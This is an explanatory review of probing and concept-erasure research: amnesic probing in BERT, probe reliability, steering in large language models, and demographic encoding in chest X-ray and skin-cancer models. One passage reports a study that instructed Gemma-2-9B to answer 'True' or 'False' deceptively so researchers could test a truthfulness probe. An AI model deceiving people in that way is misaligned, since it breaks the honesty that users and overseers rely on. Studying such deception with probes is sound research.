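*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test of that name, which erases a concept from a model's activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its own task. To erase the concept, they train a linear probe to predict it and remove the probe's directions from the activations. They repeat this with new probes until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common answer.

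Removing anything from the activations could do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from their context.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, concept erased | Word prediction, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
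| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Without erasure, BERT predicted 94% of the words, because in this version the word was visible in the input. Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than erasing random directions did, so phrase boundaries may matter a little in that setting.

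Elazar and colleagues report no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure. This is weak evidence because they tested only six concepts and erased very unequal amounts. For one concept, they removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. They caution against using the results to rank the concepts by importance.

The kinds of mistake BERT made are more convincing. When the word was hidden and the coarse part of speech erased, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say", as one would expect if it no longer had information about which kind of word belonged in the gap.

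*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the study with more precise ways of erasing a concept. Mean projection removes one direction per category, the difference between that category's average activations and the average of the rest. LEACE removes all information about the concept that a linear probe could use and distorts other information less. Each cell of the next table gives BERT's accuracy with the concept erased, followed by its accuracy with the same number of random directions erased.

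| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, random erasure hurt performance more than erasing the concept did in two of the three cases, so those two results are not evidence that BERT used the concept. With the newer methods, erasing the concept always hurt performance more than random erasure did. But erasing grammatical roles lowered performance by only 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 under the original method, so most of the original drop came from damage to other information.

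### Erasing too much

A random control can't reveal every kind of collateral damage. If grammatical role is correlated with another feature that BERT needs, removing grammatical role may also remove that feature, while removing random directions would not. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use such correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

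An invented example with two activations shows why. A task classifier uses only the sign of the first activation. The sign of the second activation is the concept, and it usually matches the sign of the first.

| Frequency | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Common | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Common | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Rare | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Rare | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe could identify the concept perfectly from the second activation alone. But many training methods favour the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups. The nearest examples are 1 unit from the boundary if the probe uses only the second activation, and √2 (about 1.41) units away if it weights both equally. A probe trained this way therefore uses both, and erasing its direction turns all the common examples into (0, 0). The task classifier can then no longer tell them apart, so amnesic probing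 would wrongly indicate that it had used the concept.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained classifiers. One of their tasks was to recognise contradictions in MultiNLI, where negation words such as "never" and "nothing" are more common in contradictions. They trained a classifier on pairs that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, as in the control datasets, and then erased negation from its activations. Its accuracy fell to chance (50%) whenever negation was correlated with the label in the data used for erasing. It did not fall that far when there was no correlation, so balancing the probe's examples helps, as it did with concept vectors.

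This test assumes that a classifier is "clean", meaning that it doesn't use negation, if negation never varied in its training. Kumar and colleagues' assumption is doubtful for real text, because the classifier might still react to negation when it appears. Clark and colleagues' networks, which were trained without watermarks, did worse when one appeared.

Their artificial dataset avoids the problem because they could change the concept in the text and measure the classifier's response. The task was to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length. After partial erasure, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before erasure. So erasure had made the classifier rely on a concept it had previously ignored.

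### Erasing too little

Jiang shows that removing only the single direction a probe found, as many researchers do, often erases none of the information. In one transformer, a probe for the number of open brackets was 100% accurate before the removal, and so was a new probe trained afterwards. If a network stores the same information twice, as in the activations (y, y), a probe may use only the first copy, and deleting that copy leaves the second intact.

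This can make a concept that a network needs look useless. In small networks trained to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones, or how three objects had been rearranged, removing one direction eliminated at most 5% of the accuracy above chance. Repeated erasure eliminated 78% to 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while less than 4% was lost when equally many random directions were removed. Jiang recommends training a new probe after every erasure to check that the concept is gone.

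*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* combines the two kinds of error in one score. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) defines completeness, C, as how fully an intervention changes the concept, and selectivity, S, as how well it preserves everything else. The reliability is their harmonic mean,

R = 2CS ÷ (C + S).

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

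Another option is to block the route that information takes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, could decode the nesting depth of brackets from small transformers, but removing the directions the probe had found had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point. However, further interventions showed that depth helped to direct the attention.

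Sharma and colleagues also trained transformers to make a verb agree with its subject. A probe identified whether the subject was singular or plural with at least 99% accuracy. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance, so the subject's grammatical number reached the output through that attention.

### Evidence from large language models

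Tense can affect the output of a modern language model. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Probes detected tense almost perfectly in both. Adding a direction for past, present or future to the activations produced a sentence in the intended tense 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen. Steering was much harder when the model had to repeat or transform a given sentence, and the best result for tense was then 73%.

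These figures are the best from a search over layers and steering strengths, and a probe judged the tense of the resulting sentences. Steering also shows only that the model responds to a push along the direction, and that push may be larger than any that occurs naturally. Still, predicting the next word of a sentence requires the right verb form, so it would be surprising if language models did not use tense.

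Whether an intervention works can depend on how the researcher trained the probe. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used a probe to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. They then replaced the part of the activations for one person that lay along the probe's direction with the same part for another person, and checked whether the model's answer moved to the second person's decade. They measured error as the average squared difference between the model's answer and that decade.

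| Direction | Error in decoding | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on intervention results | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The ordinary probe decoded the birth year best, but its error of 13.7 is what one gets with no intervention at all. The reason is visible in the formula for the weight that a probe gives to each principal direction of the activations:

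weight = covariance with the concept ÷ (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty, which is 0 for an ordinary probe. Suppose birth years have a standard deviation of 1. A useful direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. With 8,000 examples, an irrelevant direction with a variance of 0.0001 will typically have a covariance of about 0.0001 by chance, which gives it a weight of about 1.1. The probe then depends more on noise than on the useful direction. With the penalty that worked best for Llama, λ/n is 1.25, and the weights become 0.22 and 0.0001.

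The ordinary probe's decoding error is low partly because Emneby and colleagues measured it on the same 8,000 examples they used to train the probe. With its 4,096 weights, the probe could fit about half the variance of pure noise. But the same pattern appeared in a small transformer for which they had every possible input up to a certain length, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation.

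A probe can also rely on both information that the model uses and information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that uses Gemma-2-9B's activations to detect whether statements are true. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features. Removing features that were important to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that were important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

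Part of this gap arises because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their estimated effect on the answer. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they selected the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The probe's own features still had more effect than random ones, so they had some relevance to the model.

Models also differ in whether they use the information a probe can recover. Two studies used sequences generated by a process with hidden states, where the best prediction requires a running estimate of how likely each state is. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found that probes could recover this estimate from a range of open models when the models predicted nearly optimally, and that the estimate affected their predictions. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that a probe recovered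 the estimate well from OLMo-2-1B, but intervening on it had no effect. More generally, interventions had stronger effects in models that predicted the sequences more accurately. Perhaps a weaker model accumulates the right information without having learned to use it.

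## Chest X-ray models trained to detect disease, and models trained to predict race or age

Some confounders in medical images are visible objects that an experimenter could edit out. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts, mentions chest drains, rulers and left/right markers. A patient's race or age has no outline in an X-ray, so an experimenter cannot paste it in or cut it out.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays alone. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, even on scans from hospitals they had not trained on. Radiologists generally can't identify race from X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct rather than a biological one, which makes the result harder to explain.

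The researchers looked for the source of the racial information and found it almost everywhere in the image. Networks still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.96 for Black patients after the researchers capped the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone. Blanking out any one of nine squares of the image made little difference. Simple explanations did not account for this accuracy. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, the list of diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build with 0.65.

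Models may detect race partly from how the image was taken. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes the patient's position during the scan as a major contributor to race detection. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race was harder to predict in heart ultrasound videos, and that the predictions seemed to depend on known confounders. But experimenters can't directly measure a model's reliance on race as long as nobody can produce the same X-ray with a different race.

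### Race in the features of a disease model

In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) also tested whether a network trained to detect disease learns to recognise race. They trained a linear probe to predict race from the features of one such network, a standard DenseNet-121. The probe had an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues about race and use them in their decisions.

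In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues questioned that inference. They used the same scans from two public collections, CheXpert (127,118 scans) and MIMIC-CXR (183,207 scans). They trained one network to detect 14 conditions, another to predict race, and a third to predict disease, race and sex together. They also trained a disease network on White patients only, and applied the probe to two networks that had not been trained on X-rays. The table gives the AUROC for White, Asian and Black patients, with the MIMIC-CXR figures from the preprint, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021).

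| Network | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.70 / 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.73 / 0.68 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.78 |
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 / 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.80 |
| Race | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Disease, race and sex | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.97 |

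The race network scores far higher than the disease network, which scores barely higher than a network trained on ordinary photographs. The disease networks started from ImageNet weights, so the ImageNet row is their baseline before training on disease. On CheXpert, that training added at most one point. On MIMIC-CXR, it raised the score by 3 points for Black and White patients and lowered it by 2 for Asian patients. Some of these changes may be a real effect of training, but the effect is small.

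The network trained only on White patients could not use race as a shortcut, yet a probe could detect race from its features about as well as from those of the network trained on all patients. Ravichander and colleagues found the same for verb tense in sentence classifiers. The probe detected sex even more easily, with an AUROC on CheXpert of 0.91 to 0.95 for the disease network and 0.91 to 0.93 for the ImageNet network.

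### Why readable race need not affect the diagnosis

Two tasks can depend on the same features but combine them differently. Suppose the last layer before the output has two units, x₁ and x₂. The disease score is x₁ + x₂, and a probe can identify a patient's race perfectly from x₁ − x₂. If one patient has the values 3 and 1 and another has 1 and 3, both have a disease score of 4, but the probe gives 2 for the first and −2 for the second, using a difference that has no effect on the disease score.

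Glocker and colleagues contrast this case with one in which race and disease are so closely correlated that solving one task largely solves the other. The model may then use information about race to predict disease, and this is the kind of model to avoid. The probe succeeds in both cases. They compare it to a medical test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity: it would never miss a model that uses race, but it may also flag models that don't. For chest X-rays, a negative result is very unlikely, because even a network with random weights scores at least 0.67.

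This doesn't prove that the disease network ignores race, since it could still be relying on the limited information it has about race. Glocker and colleagues therefore also resampled the test set, trained a network on both tasks, and inspected the features.

### Resampling the test set

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had found that disease classifiers were more likely to label sick patients as healthy if they belonged to an under-served group. Glocker and colleagues examined this with the label "no finding", which means that the scan shows no disease. They set each network's threshold so that it wrongly gave this label to 20% of all scans that showed disease. At that threshold, this error rate for Black patients was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR.

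A gap like this can arise even if the network's miss rate depends only on age. Suppose it misses disease in 30% of sick patients under 50 and in 15% of older ones. It would then miss 22.5% of sick patients in a group where half of them are under 50, but 18% in a group where only a fifth are. In the real data, Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than the others in CheXpert and 2 to 5 years younger in MIMIC-CXR. They were also labeled "no finding" more often.

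To correct for such differences, Glocker and colleagues drew scans from the test set at random, with replacement, so that the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and the same frequency of disease. They did not retrain the networks. The table compares the results before and after this resampling for "no finding" and for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs.

| Measure | Dataset | Original, White / Black | Resampled, White / Black |
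|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled "no finding" | CheXpert | 20% / 23% | 20% / 20% |
| Wrongly labelled "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | 19% / 25% | 20% / 21% |
| Effusions detected | CheXpert | 77% / 71% | 78% / 72% |
| Effusions detected | MIMIC-CXR | 84% / 79% | 85% / 80% |

The gap for "no finding" almost disappeared, so most of it seems to have come from the mix of patients. The gap for effusion didn't shrink. On MIMIC-CXR, the network ranked Black patients' scans about as accurately as White patients' (an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.89), but it gave Black patients both fewer false alarms and fewer correct detections, as happens when a shared threshold is too high for one group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which used six chest X-ray datasets, also traces such differences to the shared threshold. On CheXpert, however, the network was slightly worse at ranking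 Black patients' scans.

When Glocker and colleagues also tested each disease network on the other dataset, the shifts stayed largely the same. On the MIMIC-CXR test set, for example, networks trained on either dataset labelled 25% of Black patients' scans with disease "no finding". This again suggests that the shifts come from the test patients rather than from something peculiar to one training set, though a bias common to both datasets would produce the same result.

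Resampling the test set can explain a gap between groups, but it doesn't change the network's errors on patients. In a hospital with MIMIC-CXR's patients, the network would still wrongly clear a quarter of the Black patients' scans that show disease. Matching the groups by age can also hide a real problem. If the network wrongly treats youth as a sign of health, it will miss disease more often in a younger group, and matching removes that difference from the results.

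### Training on both tasks and inspecting the features

The joint network was forced to learn race but did not detect disease better than the disease network. Its AUROC for both labels was 0.86 on CheXpert, compared with 0.87 for the disease network, and its results on MIMIC-CXR were essentially unchanged. This suggests that race does not help with detecting disease, though the disease network may already have had all the information about race it needed. Glocker and colleagues reply to this objection that race could be predicted much more accurately from the joint network, with an AUROC about 0.17 higher. Their reply is only a partial answer, because less accurate information about race might be enough to help.

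Some of their figures suggest that race can affect the diagnosis when a network encodes race strongly. On the original MIMIC-CXR test set, the disease network detected 84% of effusions in White patients and 79% in Black patients. The joint network detected 86% and 74%, so the gap grew from 5 points to 12. Effusion appears in 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients', so a network can gain a little accuracy by giving Black patients lower scores. The wider gap may instead be due to chance, since the comparison seems to involve a single joint network. On CheXpert, the gap grew by only about 2 points.

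Glocker and colleagues inspected the features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. In the disease network, the direction with the most variation separated healthy scans from those with an effusion, and Black and White patients did not differ significantly along it. In the joint network, sex accounted for the most variation, followed by disease, while race appeared mainly in the third and fourth directions. They took this as a sign that race and disease are largely unrelated in the network's output.

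That conclusion needs some caution, because the output layer can draw on several directions, so information about race in the third direction could still change the disease score. In both networks, the scores for effusion differed significantly between Black and White patients, even on test data balanced for age and disease. The cause could be race or something the resampling did not balance, such as how severe the effusions were or how often doctors had mislabelled them. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease networks use race, but say that their methods could miss a weak connection. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* gives a similar interpretation of the results, that any racial shortcuts were minor.

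### Varying how much age a network encodes

Comparing a disease network with a race network covers only two levels of encoding. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many networks with levels in between. These networks detected effusion in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and differed in how strongly they encoded age.

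They started with a probe, as Gichoya's group had done. The probe estimated patients' ages from the features of an ordinary effusion network, with an average error of 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion network therefore encoded some information about age, but not much.

Next, they added a second output for age to the network. During training, the shared layers change in response to both outputs:

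change = gradient for effusion + λ × gradient for age.

A positive λ encourages the shared layers to encode age, and a negative λ makes them suppress it. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary effusion classifier. Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks, using five random starting points for each of 25 values of λ, and then trained a new probe for age on each network. When λ was strongly negative, the probe did little better than guessing the average age. In Ravichander and colleagues' letter task, by contrast, a new probe could still find the letter that training was supposed to remove.

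In the last step, Brown and colleagues measured fairness with a quantity called separation. They fitted one curve for patients with an effusion and one for patients without, each showing how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age. Separation is the average steepness of the two curves, regardless of whether they rise or fall. It is zero if the error rates don't change with age. If fairness changes systematically with the amount of age information in the network, they take this as evidence of a shortcut.

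To check the test, they made two versions of the data by leaving out some patients. In the biased version, patients with an effusion were much older than those without, and in the balanced version the two groups were about the same age. The table shows the correlation between the probe's error and separation, which is negative when networks that encode more age information are less fair.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation | p-value |
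|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The test found a strong shortcut where Brown and colleagues had created the conditions for one, no shortcut where they had removed those conditions, and a weak shortcut in the original data.

Among networks that encoded age equally well, with a probe error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, average separation was 0.0016 in the 24 trained on balanced data and 0.0384 in the 43 trained on biased data. Probing alone would not have distinguished the two groups, but the networks trained on biased data were on average 24 times as unfair by this measure.

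Brown and colleagues translate a separation of 0.0384 into a 47% difference in performance per decade of life. The curves come from logistic regression, so the 47% applies to the odds, and the detection rate changes by less. If the network detects 80% of effusions at one age, the odds of detection are 4 to 1. Raising them by 47% gives about 5.9 to 1, which is a detection rate of about 85%.

### When age is medically relevant

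Effusions are more common in older people, so a doctor would reasonably take age into account. Brown and colleagues therefore call a model's use of age a shortcut only when it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They leave it to the user to decide what counts as considerable.

If two patients, aged 30 and 80, have equally ambiguous scans, a well-calibrated network gives the older one a higher probability of effusion, because effusions are more common at that age. At a fixed threshold, this correct use of age causes more false alarms among healthy older people and more missed effusions among younger people. In the original data, suppressing age seemed to make the networks slightly fairer, but also less accurate.

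Suppressing age may also remove medical information, because the shared layers may stop encoding signs of ageing that are also signs of disease. Erasing one concept from BERT similarly damaged other concepts. Brown and colleagues found that balancing the training data worked better for effusion, since it made the networks fair without reducing accuracy.

They applied the same test to race, using networks that detected an enlarged heart on CheXpert scans of Black and White patients. The more clearly a network encoded race, the less fair it was (correlation of 0.47). Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original, so the shortcut had no apparent benefit here.

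Brown and colleagues studied different labels from Glocker and colleagues and asked a different question, which could explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Shortcut testing measures how fairness changes when training makes race easier or harder to predict from a network's features. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary disease network relies on the little information about race it encodes, and Brown and colleagues say that the test detects a shortcut but not its strength. Their result is also consistent with the wider gap in Glocker and colleagues' joint network on MIMIC-CXR.

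In another case, a network for skin conditions recognised acne less reliably in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly. But the correlation between how strongly the network encoded age and how unfair its predictions were was not significant (−0.18, p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Acne might look different in older people, for instance, or the data might include too few older patients with acne.

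The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. The correlation of −0.18 for acne is close to the −0.22 that was taken as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. With more networks, the acne result might have become significant too. The size of a correlation across trained networks also depends on which values of λ the experimenter chose, so it can't be compared between tasks.

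Brown and colleagues mention further limits of the test. It is unreliable if λ doesn't change the encoding over a wide range, or if some groups are too small to measure their error rates well. It also needs demographic records and considers one attribute at a time, though others can matter too, such as sex in brain-scan models.

### Removing race from foundation models

Since 2023, much of this research has moved to foundation models, large networks that hospitals or companies can adapt to many tasks. They encode demographic information at least as clearly as the earlier disease networks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared one such model with three experienced radiologists on 480 scans and found that it encoded sex, age and race better than the radiologists could judge them. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation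 Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined another foundation model on the CheXpert scans they had used before. That model's features differed more between racial groups than those of an ordinary disease network, according to the summary in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*.

A model can encode race without being trained on X-rays. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a probe on CheXpert predicted race with an AUROC of 0.78 from RAD-DINO, which was trained on X-rays, and 0.76 from DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The paper mainly studied privacy, and found that how strongly a model encoded a patient's demographics had almost no relation to how vulnerable that patient was to a leak, although the model that encoded demographics best also leaked most.

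Researchers disagree about what such encoding does to diagnoses. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extends the probing to more datasets and to images of eyes and skin, and argues that encoding leads to fairness gaps. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind TCAV, tested this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* by removing the encoded information. They used 230,697 scans from MIMIC-CXR and six foundation models that had not been trained on those scans. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from that attribute. They then trained a new classifier on what remained and measured how far its AUROC fell for ten findings.

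| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | < 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three attributes for a probe to read, but it mattered most by far. Age also mattered, with a fall of 0.012. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in the patients' records was the best predictor of the fall and explained about half of the variation. How well a probe could read the attribute added almost nothing to the prediction.

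Removing race didn't make the models fairer either. Before the removal, the AUROC for the best-served of four racial groups was on average 0.071 higher than for the worst-served, and afterwards it was 0.070 higher. Part of that gap is probably noise, because the difference between the highest and lowest of four estimates is always positive, and some of the groups were small. When Kim and colleagues averaged over the findings first, the groups were almost equal, with AUROCs from 0.752 to 0.767.

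The fall for race may be small because the original classifier hardly used race, or because the new one found other features that served equally well. Because the classifier was retrained, the experiment tests whether race is needed, which is a weaker test than whether the original classifier relied on it. The removal was also incomplete, since a more flexible probe could still identify race with an AUROC of 0.91 and sex with 0.97. A linear classifier can't easily use the remaining information, but a fine-tuned network might, and hospitals commonly use fine-tuned models.

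## Skin-cancer and brain-scan models audited for many correlated concepts

Brown and colleagues' shortcut test for chest X-rays examines one attribute at a time, but patients' attributes are often correlated. Among people scanned for the UK Biobank, a large British health study, age has a correlation of about 0.4 with blood pressure and 0.3 with household income. Testing each attribute separately may make a network appear to use income when it only responds to age.

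*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that scores all the concepts together, and tests it on simulated pictures, networks that recognise skin cancer and two kinds of brain-scan network.

### How the auditing dataset affects a probe

Suppose a network detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and ignores the rulers that appear in some of the photographs. Whether a probe can predict the rulers from the network's melanoma score then depends on the auditing dataset. If rulers are equally common in photographs with and without melanoma, the probe can't predict them. If they appear next to every melanoma and nowhere else, the probe can predict them almost perfectly, even though the network is the same.

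Rane and colleagues mention two other problems with scoring concepts separately. A probe might find sex, age and income in a disease network that mainly relies on something else, and researchers couldn't tell from the scores that their list was incomplete. The scores are also hard to compare, because researchers use accuracy for categories such as sex and the share of variance explained (R²) for numbers such as age.

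### How ICON divides a layer's variance

ICON starts with two tables, each with one row per example in the auditing dataset. Table H contains the activations of one layer, and Table C contains the values of all the concepts and the label. Rane and colleagues include the label because it can stand in for genuine signs of disease that the network may have learned but nobody has annotated. They rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

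They then use partial least squares, a statistical technique for relating two large tables. It finds a weighted sum of the units, Hu, and a weighted sum of the concepts, Cv, that vary together as much as possible:

maximise Cov(Hu, Cv), where u and v are weight vectors of length 1.

ICON subtracts from each table the part that the table's weighted sum accounts for, then searches the remainder for another pair of weighted sums. It stops when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. The subtractions make the weighted sums of units uncorrelated, so ICON can add their variances without double-counting.

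Each weighted sum of concepts is still a mixture, perhaps of "ruler" and "melanoma", so the credit has to be divided. ICON takes the concepts in order of the size of their weights and adds them one by one to a regression that predicts Hu. Each concept gets the variance it explains beyond the concepts already added. Its importance in the layer is the total over all pairs:

importance of c = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² × ΔSSᵢ(c) ÷ Var(H).

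Here ΔSSᵢ(c) is the extra variance that c explains in the i-th weighted sum of units, ‖γᵢ‖² measures how strongly the layer's units vary with that sum, and Var(H) is the layer's total variance. ICON reports the remaining variance as unexplained. The importances and the unexplained share always add up to 1, so the scale is the same for every layer and type of concept.

An invented layer with a single unit shows the effect of this rule. Some pictures have a microscope's rim around the edge and some have a timestamp, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. The unit responds only to the microscope:

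h = 0.8 × microscope + noise.

With all variables rescaled, h has a correlation of 0.8 with the microscope and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with the timestamp. Squaring these correlations shows that the microscope alone explains 64% of the variance in h and the timestamp alone explains 23%. ICON starts with the microscope because it has the larger weight, and adding the timestamp then explains no further variance.

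| Rule | Microscope | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept on its own | 64% | 23% |
| Each concept added last | 41% | 0% |
| Average over both orders | 52% | 12% |
| ICON | 64% | 0% |

The remaining 36% is noise, which ICON reports as unexplained.

In any such regression, the credit each variable gets depends on the order in which the variables are added. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls this a "first come first serve system" and recommends averaging over all orders, which gives the Shapley value. For two correlated variables, this splits the shared part equally, according to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021). But the timestamp then gets 12% even though the unit does not use it. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls this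 undesirable, because a variable can get credit merely for being associated with one that matters. ICON avoids the problem here by giving the shared part to the stronger concept.

### A simulation with known importances

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. They trained 90 networks to predict a yes-or-no label and chose concepts from a pool of 100. Fifteen of the concepts affected the pictures, and two of those were confounders because they also affected the label. The other 85 had no effect on the pictures, so their true importance was zero, but 60 of them had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.6 with a concept that did affect them.

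For each concept that affected the pictures, the true importance was the share of a layer's variance that came from varying that concept in the program. The researchers rescaled the true and the estimated importances so that each set added up to 1. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets. If the true importances of two concepts are 70% and 30%, and the estimates are 50% and 30%, plus 20% for an irrelevant concept, the error is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.2.

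| Layer | ICON's error | Best other method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The comparison included probes, two kinds of concept vector and four standard statistical measures. In the last two rows, the best alternative to ICON was to add each concept to a regression that already included all the others. This worked as well as ICON at the output, but at the second-last layer it needed about 5,000 pictures to match the accuracy ICON reached with a few hundred.

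Chance correlations probably explain the difference in sample size. In 500 pictures, an irrelevant concept explains about 0.2% of a unit's variance by chance, so 25 such concepts together explain about 5%, which is a lot if the relevant concepts don't explain much either. ICON leaves out most of this noise because it keeps only the strongest pairs. This helps in practice because medical datasets often have annotations for only a few hundred patients.

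The simulation also confirmed that probes are sensitive to correlations. Their scores for an irrelevant concept were 8 to 12 times as high when the concept had a correlation of 0.6 with a relevant concept as when it had none. ICON's scores were at most 1.2 times as high.

Rane and colleagues defined importance as a share of variance. Probes and concept vectors don't measure that, so part of their error in the table reflects a difference in scale, as the researchers acknowledge. More importantly, the 15 concepts that affected the pictures were independent of each other. Whenever two concepts were correlated, at most one of them could affect the network, so it was correct to give all the shared variance to one of them. The simulation therefore doesn't show how ICON performs when a network uses two correlated concepts.

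### Networks trained with a microscope artefact

The skin-cancer experiment used 24,536 photographs of skin conditions in nine classes. Rane and colleagues trained ten networks, inserting an artificial microscope artefact into between 0 and 90% of the melanoma images and into no others. They audited them all on the same test pictures, in which 10% of melanomas had the artefact. The concepts were the nine classes and nine artefacts, such as rulers, plasters and skin markings.

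They measured each network's reliance on the artefact with a removal test, which compared accuracy on test pictures with the artefact, at the same percentage as in training, and on the same pictures without it. The artefact raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points in the 10% network, about 1.3 in the 40% network and 7.0 in the 90% network.

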